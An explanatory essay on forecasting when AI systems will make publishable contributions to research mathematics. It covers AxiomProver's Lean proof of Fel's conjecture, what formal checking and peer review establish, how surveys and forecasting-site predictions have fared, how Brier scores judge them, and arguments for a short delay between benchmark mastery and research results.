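# Forecasting when AI systems will make publishable contributions to research mathematics

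## What counts as a publishable contribution

Research mathematicians prove new statements and publish the proofs in journals after peer review. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have recently begun to contribute. In May 2026 the startup Axiom Math claimed that five leading journals had accepted papers built on proofs by its system AxiomProver, and that people had written the articles around the proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). A week earlier OpenAI had announced that one of its models had solved the planar unit distance problem. Paul Erdős posed this problem in 1946, when he asked how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart.

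People had long tried to forecast when AI systems would make publishable contributions to research mathematics, and how long this would take after the systems had mastered the standard tests of mathematical skill. Such a forecast can be judged right or wrong only if it defines what counts as a contribution. A result is *publishable* if it meets the standard for acceptance by a named class of journal, whether or not anyone has submitted it. It is *published* once a peer-reviewed journal has accepted it. A *preprint*, a paper posted publicly (usually on the server arXiv) before or without review, does not count as published.

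### Theorems, proofs and research

Suppose a country has only 3-unit and 5-unit coins, and its shopkeepers give no change. Nobody can pay 1, 2, 4 or 7 units, but people can pay every amount from 8 up. That last claim is a theorem, a statement that somebody has proved. A proof is an argument that covers every case. Here 8 is 3+5, 9 is 3+3+3 and 10 is 5+5, and adding 3-unit coins to one of those reaches every larger amount. The fact that people can pay 8, 9 and 10 is a lemma, a smaller result used in proving a bigger one.

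A counterexample is a case that refutes a general statement. For example, coins of 4 and 6 refute the statement that any two coins leave only finitely many amounts out of reach, because they never add up to an odd number. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but nobody has proved. A famous example is the Collatz conjecture, which is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd.

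Students can assume that an exam question has an answer and that known methods will find it. Researchers have to choose the question and often repair it too. The guess about two coins becomes true if we add the condition that no number above 1 divides both of them, and finding that condition is part of the work. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI and formal proof, describes research as choosing questions, developing definitions and conjectures, finding arguments and communicating the results. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao treats problem solving as one component and gives theory building at least equal weight.

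Some tests fall between the exam and research. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) is part of a project in which mathematicians ask AI systems to prove statements from the mathematicians' own unpublished work. The mathematicians already have proofs, so the statements are not *open problems*, which are questions with no known answer when work on them begins. A system that proves one of these statements has done research-level proving, but someone else chose the question and knew it could be answered.

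### One result, from conjecture to journal

The coins lead to a real case. Mathematicians call the set of payable amounts a numerical semigroup and the unpayable amounts its gaps. They also attach a polynomial to each set of coins. Write a series with a term $z^s$ for every payable amount $s$, then multiply by $(1-z^d)$ for every coin $d$. For coins of 3 and 5 almost everything cancels and $1-z^{15}$ remains. The exponents in this polynomial determine a sequence of numbers $K_0, K_1, K_2$ and so on. In 2022 Leonid Fel conjectured that one can get the same numbers from the gaps:

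$$K_p=\sum_{r=0}^{p}\binom{p}{r}\,T_{p-r}(\sigma)\,G_r+\frac{2^{p+1}}{p+1}\,T_{p+1}(\delta)$$

Here $G_r$ is the sum of the $r$-th powers of the gaps, $\sigma$ and $\delta$ depend only on the coin values, and the polynomials $T_n$ are the same for every set of coins. When $p=0$, the formula reduces to the number of gaps plus half of (the sum of the coins minus 1). For coins 3 and 5, this is 4 + 3.5 = 7.5, which matches the 15/2 given by the polynomial $1-z^{15}$.

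AxiomProver proved Fel's conjecture for every $p$ and every set of coins. In *Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups*, Chen, Cummins and colleagues (2026) list everything the system was given: a statement of the conjecture in ordinary mathematical language with its definitions, a one-line instruction to state and prove it in Lean (a language for computer-checked proofs), and a version number. The system produced two files, one with the formal statement and one with the formal proof. Axiom Math's *Proof of Concept* (2026) adds that nobody gave hints, supplied lemmas or patched the proof once the run had started.

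The argument is mostly careful bookkeeping. It starts with the series that has a term for every whole number and subtracts the terms for the gaps, which leaves the payable amounts. Multiplying by the coin factors puts Fel's polynomial on one side and the gaps on the other. Replacing $z$ with $e^t$ then expands each term into a series in powers of its exponent, and comparing the coefficients of each power of $t$ on both sides gives the formula. The write-up does this in seven short lemmas.

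After the result was found and checked, people wrote the paper without AI. The preprint is dated 3 February 2026, and its acknowledgments thank anonymous referees for corrections, so people also submitted and reviewed it. A co-author's publication list places Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026), *Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups*, in volume 224 of the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*. That entry names only five of the preprint's 21 authors, the five whom the preprint marks as mathematical contributors. Neither version lists AxiomProver as an author.

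Many results stop earlier on this path. Tao notes that the online database of Erdős's problems holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, including many that no expert has yet volunteered to vouch for. He adds stages after acceptance, in which other mathematicians absorb a result and eventually put it in textbooks.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs so that a computer can check every step. Translating mathematics into such a language is called *formalization*, and it draws on Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics already formalized. If a proof of the coin theorem omitted the amount 10, Lean would reject it because the proof would not cover 10, 13, 16 and so on.

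*Parity of $k$-differentials in genus zero and one* (2026), another paper built on AxiomProver's work, explains what passing the formal check means. The proof file compiles, contains no "sorry" (the word that marks a missing step), relies only on three standard axioms, and proves the statement in the separate problem file. A pass is very strong evidence that the formal statement is true. In that paper, however, the statement was a single lemma, so the check did not by itself cover the rest of the paper.

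People still have to check that the formal statement in Lean is the intended one. Suppose a careless translation of the coin theorem allowed negative numbers of coins. Then 3+3−5 would make 1, so every amount would be payable, and Lean would accept an easy proof of the wrong theorem. AxiomProver wrote its own formal version of Fel's conjecture, so a mathematician has to compare that version with the original. Axiom Math's public collection of files, *Fel's conjecture on syzygies of numerical semigroups*, makes this easier by separating the statement from the proof.

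Lean also cannot check whether a theorem is new. *AxiomProver* (2026), a page on the personal website wal.sh, reports that after another AxiomProver paper was posted, its theorem, though correct, turned out to be one that Leon Mirsky had proved in 1947.

### What referees and editors judge

Few journals publish an account of how they judge papers, but the *Annals of Statistics* does. Under its *Manuscript handling procedures*, an associate editor screens each submission for clarity, interest to readers, and novelty and originality. Papers that pass go to referees, outside experts whose reports inform the editor's decision. The journal asks referees to do their best to check correctness, though its *Guidelines for referees* leave final responsibility with the authors.

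The most selective journals in pure mathematics often judge a result's importance before checking its proof. In *Judging Importance before Checking Correctness*, Greiffenhagen drew on 95 interviews with editors and publishers and found that top journals ask senior experts for a "quick opinion" on whether a result matters. The paper goes to a full review, where a referee works through the proof, only if that opinion is favourable. A journal can therefore reject a correct proof before anyone has checked it, and verifying the proof in Lean does not help at that stage.

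A full review does not guarantee correctness either. The editors in Greiffenhagen's companion article, *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, accept this and still value refereeing because it "adds a bit of certainty". A recent case shows why they are modest about it: Axiom Math reports that its engineers, while formalizing a published proof about finite simple groups, found counterexamples to an assertion that the proof relied on. (Other proofs of the theorem stand.)

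Specialist journals publish results that people in one area will care about. *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals in the field, publishes results that matter well beyond one area, and *Annals-level* means comparable to those papers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the guide to a set of open problems for AI systems, offers a useful scale. A "Solid Result" would please a strong researcher in the area but get little attention outside it. A "Major Advance" is one that the median person in a field as broad as number theory would notice. A "Breakthrough" would interest the median mathematician, whatever their field.

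These scales do not closely match journal standards. To qualify for Epoch AI's lowest tier, a problem must be at least ten years old and two independent teams must have tried it. Fel's conjecture was about four years old when AxiomProver proved it, too recent to qualify, yet a respected combinatorics journal accepted the paper. Thomas Bloom, one of the three mathematicians who vetted the problems for Epoch AI, expects every mathematician to find some of the choices puzzling because tastes differ so much. If a forecast about "Annals-level" work does not require an actual acceptance, its outcome will therefore depend on the judge's taste.

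### What a forecast has to fix

Tao's AI capability conjecture is that *some* AI tools will soon manage *some* research tasks in *some* fields, at *some* cost and with *some* level of supervision, success rate and quality. Each "some" is a blank, and filling the blanks differently gives different predictions. A usable forecast has to specify the field, cost, supervision, success rate and quality, and name the event that would settle it.

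Autonomy is the hardest criterion to apply. In the narrow sense, a result is *autonomous* if people gave no mathematical input beyond the statement of the problem, and *AI-assisted* if they supplied ideas, hints or selection along the way. Axiom Math's own list for October 2026 includes a refinement of a theorem about the Collatz conjecture that AxiomProver developed autonomously, a proof that took weeks of collaboration between people and AI, and papers in which AxiomProver mainly formalized the mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes much more demanding senses, such as a system that selects interesting discoveries itself, or one that starts from the foundations alone. In April that paper found no generally accepted case of an AI making a discovery on its own, outside narrow domains where a program searches a fixed space. By July Epoch AI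 was writing of "significant autonomous contributions", with the unit distance problem as its example. OpenAI announced its model's result on that problem between those dates, which probably explains most of the difference, although the model was given Erdős's question and did not choose it.

The field of mathematics matters because a success may reflect the choice of problem. Chen and colleagues picked Fel's conjecture partly because they expected Mathlib could support the proof, so their success is weak evidence about areas that Mathlib covers less.

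Success rates are hard to find. Tao complains that people report their successes but not their failures, often without disclosing the number of attempts or the computing power used. First Proof's second batch is an exception. According to Aarhus University, about thirty expert referees graded the answers blind. Seven of the ten problems received a passing answer from at least one of four systems, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. This is a combined result, so each system may have solved fewer than seven.

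A forecast could be settled when Lean accepts a proof or when a journal accepts the paper. Lean's acceptance comes early but doesn't show whether the result is new or important. Journal acceptance takes longer and is much harder to dispute. The table applies some possible wordings of the forecasting question to Fel's conjecture.

| Wording | Does this result settle it? |
|---|---|
| An AI system proves an open conjecture without hints | Yes, if one trusts Axiom Math's account of the run |
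| A peer-reviewed journal accepts a paper whose main theorem an AI system proved | Yes, on the co-author's listing |
| An AI system writes a paper that a journal accepts | No: people wrote it |
| An AI system chooses a worthwhile question and answers it | No: people chose the question |
| An AI system proves an Annals-level theorem | No: this is a specialist result |
| An AI system solves half of a fixed list of open problems | No: one success gives no rate |
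| An AI system proves a publishable theorem for under $1,000 | Unknown: Axiom Math gave no cost |

The "yes" in the top row depends partly on testimony. Anyone can confirm the proof by running Lean on the public files, but that cannot show how AxiomProver arrived at it.

The two "yes" rows also have different dates. The proof existed by 3 February 2026, and the journal reference was on the co-author's list by 25 June. The acceptance showed that the result had been publishable since about February, corrections aside. The *publication lag* is the time between a finished proof and its acceptance. The *research lag* is the time between a stated score on a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) and a stated kind of new result. Anyone who measures the research lag has to say whether it ends with the proof or with journal acceptance.

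## What was forecast, and how the forecasts have fared

People have forecast dates for machine-proved theorems since at least 2000. The AI researchers who answered the largest surveys expected results that were partly achieved by 2026 to take decades. Members of forecasting websites expected shorter waits, and have since moved their dates earlier for journal papers but not for the most famous open problems. Few of the forecasts have reached their deadlines, and several could be judged right or wrong depending on how one reads a word or two in the question.

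### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues asked 352 of them when AI would reach 32 milestones, with each person answering for only a few. One milestone required AI to prove theorems "routinely and autonomously", to the standard of the top mathematics journals at the time of the survey, and to come up with the theorems itself.

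The combined forecast of the 31 people asked about mathematical research reached a 50% probability after 43.4 years, in late 2059. No other milestone on the list came later. Respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task after 45 years, only slightly later than their date for mathematical research.

Respondents also expected AI to take 33.8 years to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard undergraduate exam whose problems have known answers. The two forecasts imply a gap of almost ten years between mastering contest problems and doing research, though this is rough because different people answered the two questions. The real gap looks much shorter. AI systems came close to the world's best high-school contestants in 2025 and were solving decades-old open problems on their own by May 2026, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling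 with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. However, high-school contests are easier than the Putnam, and solving a few open problems is not the same as doing research routinely.

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, put the same question to researchers in the autumn of 2023. This time 2,778 people replied, with about 250 answers for each task. The 50% date for publishable theorems moved forward to 2045, 22 years after the survey. The 2023 survey also included the harder task of taking a list of long-standing unsolved problems and "solv[ing] one without more input from humans". The examples included the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered prizes since 2000, and of which mathematicians had solved one by 2023. Respondents expected an AI system to solve a problem of this kind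 in 2050, 27 years after the survey.

These medians come from a calculation that matters for judging them. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ to each person's pairs, showing the probability that person $i$ gave to the milestone arriving within $t$ years. They then averaged the curves:

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

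The median is the $t$ at which $F(t)$ reaches one half. Because $F$ averages the forecasts of enthusiasts and doubters, it is very spread out. In 2023 the combined forecast put the chance of machines outperforming people at every task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. The forecast for publishable theorems had nearly the same median, so respondents probably gave that roughly a 10% chance by 2027 too.

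I would not rely on the exact size of the drop from 43 years to 22 either, because the first figure comes from only 31 people. The answers also depended heavily on how the question was asked. Half of the respondents named years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task within 17 years, while the second group's implied 34 years. Grace and colleagues also found that forecasts for tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys moved earlier by an average of one year, with a standard deviation of two years, so most of the change in the mathematics forecast probably happened between 2016 and 2022.

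AI Impacts published the newest edition of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, so none of them had seen the results of 2025 or 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042, five years earlier than those in 2023 had. The survey probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents.

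### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has run LEAP, a panel on AI, since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its members, who include "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, so their answers are more considered than those in most polls.

In August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar numbers. The experts differed far more from one another than the three groups did. For 2030, the most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 50%, while the most pessimistic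 quarter gave 10% or less.

Some of this disagreement was about what counted as substantial assistance. Optimists tended to include any meaningful speedup of joint human and AI work, while pessimists tended to read the phrase narrowly. One pessimist pointed out that the criteria require a contribution "likely not producible without AI".

Many pessimists also brought up the prize rules. At least two years must pass between the publication of a solution and the award, and the only award so far came more than seven years after publication. Someone who thought the question depended on the award could expect AI to solve a problem in 2029 and still give a very low probability for 2030. The median of 20% therefore mixes opinions about AI with opinions about the Clay Institute's timetable.

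The panel's experts were computer scientists, people from industry, economists and staff at policy think tanks. At least one mathematician took part, but mathematicians were not a separate group, so the results can't show whether they would have answered differently from the other experts.

### Forecasting websites

Metaculus is a website whose members forecast the probability or date of an event, and which combines their answers. Three of its questions concern journals, so they are about *published* work:

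- Metaculus' *When will a computer program be listed as an author in journal...* is about an article in *Annals of Mathematics*.
- Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published in a top 50...* (2022) is about the 50 highest scientific journals in the Scimago rankings.
- Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability...* (2024) is about a Millennium Prize Problem, and also requires that a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publish the proof or disproof.

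The median dates moved as follows between January 2025 and June 2026.

| Event | Median in January 2025 | Median in June 2026 | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program listed as an author in *Annals* | May 2030 | December 2028 | From 5.3 years to 2.5 |
| AI-written paper in a top-50 journal | June 2029 | November 2027 | From 4.5 years to 1.4 |
| Independent AI solution of a Millennium Prize Problem, published in a journal | March 2034 | December 2035 | From 9.2 years to 9.5 |

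The forecasters changed their minds about *Annals* more than the table suggests. In January 2025 they put a quarter of their probability on dates before 22 July 2025, but the question was still open after that date. If they had learned nothing else in the meantime, they should have spread that probability over later years, which would put the new median at around 2034 by a rough calculation from their quartiles. Their median moved to 2028 instead, so the news of those seventeen months brought it forward by about five years.

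The same thing happened with the top-50 question. In August 2025 forecasters gave a 25% chance that it would happen before 21 December 2025, and that date also passed without a qualifying publication. By June 2026 their 25% date had moved to 1 August 2026. They may have been allowing for a stunt, since a journal could name a program as an author, or publish an AI-written article as a curiosity, in any month.

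The Millennium Prize forecast moved later despite rapid progress, but I would give this movement very little weight. Forecasters gave a 39.3% chance of the event before 2030 in a January 2025 copy of the question, and 26.5% in June 2026. Part of the fall is expected, since seventeen months of the five-year window passed without the event. A few new forecasters could account for the rest, because there were only 14 at the first date and 17 at the second.

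*Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is a looser question that does not require journal publication, and it attracted many more people. In November 2025, 230 forecasters put the chance at 38%. All of these forecasts predate July 2026, when AI helped to settle the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra, so they are a poor guide to what the same people would say now.

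The forecasts seem to depend at least as much on who is answering as on how the question is worded. The Metaculus question requires an AI system to work independently and a journal to publish the result, while LEAP's requires only substantial assistance from AI. This stricter wording should make the Metaculus event less likely, but Metaculus's 14 forecasters gave it a 39% chance of happening before 2030, while LEAP's experts gave their easier event only 20% by 2030.

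*Benchmark Gap #4* is the only forecast here that directly measures the delay between benchmarks and research. It is a question on Manifold, a website where people trade on forecasts with play money. The delay starts when a single AI model solves at least 95% of three older tests: miniF2F (contest problems in formal languages), MATH (contest problems in ordinary language), and the science and mathematics part of MMLU (a multiple-choice exam). It ends when a published mathematics paper lists an AI as first author or joint first author.

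In April 2025, traders expected this to take 37 months, and their forecast was still 37 months in December. The market had only nine traders, so the most likely explanation is that nobody was paying attention. The forecast combines the research lag with the publication lag, so a slow journal would lengthen the wait even if the AI were ready.

Another Manifold market, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), tracks a bet on whether AI will be able to write *Annals*-quality papers in number theory by March 2030. It stood at 63% in April 2026.

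### Individual forecasts

In 2000 the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers forecast that there would first be a "golden age" in which computers did the routine work while mathematicians concentrated on deeper ideas. He thought this was unlikely to last long. He expected that later in the century computers would prove theorems well enough for research in pure mathematics to be "completely revolutionized".

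Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University believe the golden age has begun, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Gowers's order of events was a good guess, and he made it when few people were thinking about the question. But his hundred-year window made the timing very easy to get right. His prediction that the golden age will be short is riskier, and it's too early to tell whether it's correct.

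In 2023, Terence Tao wrote that he expected the AI of 2026, if used properly, to be a trustworthy co-author in mathematical research. How well this forecast has fared depends on what one expects of a co-author. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao called 2025 the year when AI "really started being useful for many different tasks". According to the article, some AI results were already on par with those in professional journals.

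The "trustworthy" part of Tao's forecast is harder to defend. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that language models tend to fill gaps in a proof with plausible text, and that they could not yet produce a delicate 150-page argument. If "used properly" includes checking the proof in Lean, the forecast looks about right for results that people can formalize. It was too optimistic if it meant that a mathematician can rely on a long argument from the model without checking it.

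In January 2025 the head of Google DeepMind said that his company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium Prize Problem, and gave a timeline of a year or a year and a half. The problem turned out to concern the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Many of the optimists on the LEAP panel cited his statement as evidence. The longer timeline ended in July 2026. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a count which the AI evaluation organisation METR compiled that August, includes three problems from well-known lists that people had solved with AI that year, none of them a Millennium Prize Problem.

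One pessimist on the LEAP panel relied on the president of the Clay Institute, who thought in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious to these problems. The president gave no date, so nobody can judge whether that forecast was right.

Early in 2026 Chenyang An forecast that by December 2026 the best AI systems would produce more correct and nontrivial proofs than a randomly chosen professional mathematician on hard problems the systems had not seen before. This is clearer than most claims about "superhuman" mathematics because it specifies which human the AI is compared with. To score it, though, someone would have to persuade a random sample of professional mathematicians to take the same test. A number theorist given a problem in topology would probably do badly, so an AI could win through breadth alone and still be worse than every specialist in the specialist's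 own field.

### How the wording decides the verdict

The *Annals* question depends as much on who is listed as an author as on what AI systems can do. If an AI system proves a great theorem and *Annals* accepts a paper that people wrote about it, the question stays open unless they list the system as an author. AxiomProver was not listed on the paper about Fel's conjecture. A rule that only people can be authors would keep the question open indefinitely, however good the systems became.

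A program with no general mathematical ability can also settle a question like this. In 1990 the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A*, which later accepted the paper on Fel's conjecture, published a short proof whose only listed author was Shalosh B. Ekhad, the name Doron Zeilberger gives to his computer. If the question had been about that journal, that proof would have settled it more than thirty years ago.

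The word "written" in the top-50 question excludes an article that people write around an AI system's proof. The rankings cover all the sciences, so an AI-written article about medicine could settle the question without any new mathematics.

The AI Impacts milestone avoids these problems because it concerns publishable theorems and does not require a journal to accept anything. It uses the standards of journals "today", so it would not change if journals became stricter in response to many AI papers. But an outsider may not be able to tell when the milestone has been reached. The 2023 edition of the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not the laboratory chose to.

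The short version of the milestone is also much easier than the full one. In the main text of their paper, Grace and colleagues shorten the milestone to proving theorems publishable in top journals. By that wording, AI arguably reached it in 2026, about nineteen years before the median forecast. The full version in the appendix adds that the system must do this routinely and autonomously, and must come up with the theorems. The proof of Fel's conjecture was a single success on a question people chose, so on that evidence AI had still not met the full milestone, though it was much closer than the respondents expected.

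Respondents expected AI to produce publishable theorems five years before it solved a famous open problem, but the famous problem may have come first. That milestone requires an AI to solve one problem from a list of long-standing unsolved ones, without further human input. METR includes the Jacobian conjecture, which is on Stephen Smale's well-known list of problems for the 21st century, among the problems solved with AI in 2026. If the system needed no mathematical help, it reached the milestone about 24 years before the median forecast date. The theorem milestone requires steady output and good choice of questions, while the other requires a single success on a problem that people have already chosen. The respondents' order would make sense if famous problems only required more of the same ability.

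The surveys' forecasts depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, respondents asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% date of 2047. Those asked the same about every *occupation* gave 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. The gap was still 56 years in the newest edition, according to Portfolio, and the researchers aren't sure why. Given an effect this large, asking about "published" rather than "publishable" mathematics could easily move a forecast by several years.

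The table below lists the main forecasts and their status. Questions listed as open were open on the date given.

| Forecast | Date made | What has to happen | Outcome so far | Formally resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers | 2000 | Computers revolutionize pure mathematical research within the century | Under way | No procedure for it |
| Grace and colleagues, first survey | 2016 | AI "routinely and autonomously" proves theorems fit for top journals and chooses them: 50% by 2059 | Partly met, far ahead of the median | No procedure for it |
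| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | 2023 | The same: 50% by 2045 | Partly met, far ahead of the median | No procedure for it |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 survey | 2023 | AI solves a long-standing problem "without more input from humans": 50% by 2050 | Arguably met in July 2026 | No procedure for it |
| Tao | 2023 | AI of 2026 is a trustworthy co-author if used properly | Right for proofs that people can check formally, doubtful for others | No procedure for it |
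| Metaculus | January 2025 | *Annals* lists a program as an author: median May 2030 | Median moved to December 2028 | Open in June 2026 |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | A top-50 journal publishes an AI-written paper: median June 2029 | Median moved to November 2027 | Open in June 2026 |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | Independent AI solution of a Millennium Prize Problem, published in a journal: median March 2034 | Median moved to December 2035 | Open in June 2026 |
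| Manifold | April 2025 | AI is first or joint first author of a published paper, 37 months after mastering three tests | The paper on Fel's conjecture does not qualify | Open in December 2025 |
| LEAP | August–September 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem: 20% by 2030 | None in METR's count of August 2026 | First date is 2027 |
| An | Early 2026 | AI out-proves a random professional mathematician by December 2026 | Needs a test that includes mathematicians | No procedure for it |

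Unlike the *Annals* question, *Benchmark Gap #4* does not require an AI to be listed as an author. Its creator would also accept an AI credited with "significant contributions to both deciding what to prove and the actual proof". Proving the theorem is not enough, because the creator wants evidence of an AI doing a mathematician's whole job. AxiomProver's work on Fel's conjecture therefore does not qualify here either, even if one ignores the list of authors.

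### Scoring the forecasts

Forecasters often use the Brier score to compare a probability with what happened. If $p$ is the probability and $o$ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

$$B=(p-o)^2$$

In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 39% chance to an independent, published AI solution of a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030. If it happens, their Brier score on this question will be $0.61^2$, or about 0.37. Lower scores are better, so this would be worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by answering 50% to every question. If it doesn't happen, their score will be $0.39^2$, or about 0.15, which is better than 0.25.

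It would be a mistake to conclude from a score of 0.37 that they were bad forecasters. People who say 39% expect to see the event about four times in ten. Suppose that they are perfectly calibrated, which means that events to which they give 39% happen 39% of the time. Their average score on such questions will be

$$0.39\times 0.372+0.61\times 0.152\approx 0.238$$

That is only 0.012 better than the coin. Their score on a single question typically differs from the average by about 0.11, so one question is almost useless for detecting the advantage. Detecting it clearly, at two standard errors, would take roughly 300 independent questions.

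If a rival forecaster had given the event an 80% chance and it happened, the rival's probability would have been about twice that of the Metaculus forecasters. That would be a reason to shift some trust towards the rival, but only by a factor of two, and anyone with a long record on other questions should keep most of their reputation.

Asking many questions about AI and mathematics would help less in judging forecasters than asking the same number of independent questions. If one system solved a Millennium Prize Problem on its own, that could settle both LEAP's question and isinlor's, and a journal acceptance would then settle Metaculus's. Someone who was generally optimistic about AI would look skilled on all three for the same reason.

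Scores also depend on how easy the question is. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, set a deadline of July 2025. In November 2024, 73 forecasters gave this a 1% chance. No AI system managed it, so their score was 0.0001, close to perfect, but almost anybody would have scored well. The gap between 0.0001 and 0.37 therefore mostly reflects the difference in difficulty between the two questions.

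Forecasters can be compared fairly only if they answered the same question at about the same time. LEAP's panel comes closest, since its members all answered within four weeks. Experts, superforecasters and the public gave such similar answers that the results will probably not show whether experts forecast better than the other two groups. The results could be more useful for comparing the experts with one another, since they were split. An expert who gave 10% for 2030 will get a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.81 if AI has solved or substantially helped to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by then, and 0.01 if it hasn't. An expert who gave 50% will get 0.25 either way.

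## The case for a short delay

Some people expect research results to follow benchmark success within months. They think a system that can solve hard test problems already has most of what it needs to prove new theorems. Their case has four premises: computers can check proofs, more computation per problem produces more results, many open problems require only a small extension of known work, and trying an idea now takes almost no effort. All four are about producing publishable proofs. Journal review takes additional time, so forecasts that depend on acceptance would come true later even if the whole case is right.

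### Checkable proofs

Language models begin as predictors of text. As Williamson (2026) explains in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, developers show a neural network a passage, and the network gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). The developers then adjust the network's settings to make the actual next token slightly more likely. After training on much of the internet this way, the model can write something that looks like a proof, but a plausible mistake may be as likely as a correct step.

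Checking comes in at the next stage, which developers call post-training. If the proofs are in Lean, the loop can work like this:

1. Developers collect statements in Lean, partly by having a model translate theorems from ordinary language.
2. The model writes many attempted proofs of each statement.
3. Lean accepts or rejects each attempt.
4. Developers adjust the model so that the steps in the accepted proofs become more likely.
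5. The adjusted model tries again, including on statements it failed to prove before.

Jiang and colleagues point out that a proof checker gives feedback during training and later filters the system's answers, so that people only have to look at proofs that passed. Few subjects have anything like this. A company that wanted to train a model to write good history essays in the same way would need people to grade millions of essays.

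The usual objection to Lean-checked proofs matters less in training than it seems to. Lean may have checked a mistranslation of the theorem, or a theorem that isn't new, but the proof is still correct and the model can still learn from it, unless the mistranslation made the statement trivial.

The OpenAI model behind the unit distance result wrote its proof in ordinary prose, which Lean cannot check, and this is a harder problem for the premise. Williamson notes that the leading laboratories keep many details of post-training secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the model's ability came from a loop like the one above. Defenders can reply that even people usually find a proof much easier to check than to discover. OpenAI asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to check this one, and he recalls in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026)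 that he soon convinced himself it was right. The argument was short, which helped, and Victor Wang, another contributor, thinks people would have been less willing to check a longer one.

### More computation per problem

Suppose a system has a probability $p$ of solving a problem in one attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

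With $p$ at 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and three hundred give 95%. A laboratory can therefore get reliable results from a system that nearly always fails, provided it can easily pick out a correct proof from hundreds of candidates.

Some systems also use the attempts that fell short. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve searches for computer programs that build mathematical objects, and a scoring rule measures how good each object is. A language model reads several of the best programs so far and writes similar ones. The system scores these, keeps the best and repeats the process.

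Williamson and his colleagues used this method to study how large a hypercube (the higher-dimensional version of a square or cube) a certain network contains. The network consists of all the orderings of $n$ objects, with two orderings connected if swapping two objects turns one into the other. Ten objects already have more than 3.6 million orderings, so exhaustive search soon becomes infeasible. The team scored each program by the dimension of the hypercubes it found, averaged over values of $n$ from 10 to 50. Overnight, AlphaEvolve produced a program that did much better than anything they had found before and seemed to work for every $n$. The mathematicians then spent several days working out what the program was doing, and ended up with hypercubes whose dimension grows like $n\log n$, which is within a constant factor of the best possible.

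This worked because the question allows partial credit. A hypercube of dimension 20 is better than one of dimension 19, whereas half a proof may be worth nothing and may be impossible to recognize as half a proof. AlphaEvolve's record is mixed even on suitable questions. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians tried it on 67 problems and slightly improved the best known results for 23.

More attempts don't help if the model never considers the idea the proof needs, because then $p$ is zero. If $p$ is one in a million, an even chance of success takes about 700,000 attempts, which could be very expensive. According to Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, OpenAI's claimed solution of a version of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars of computing. Supporters of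 a short delay can accept such costs, because a single new result can end the research lag and only one company has to be willing to pay for it. A forecast about routine or cheap results would have to allow time for prices to fall.

### Problems close to known work

A model's training text covers far more mathematics than anyone could read. This could shorten the delay if many open problems can be solved by combining ideas from fields whose experts rarely talk to one another.

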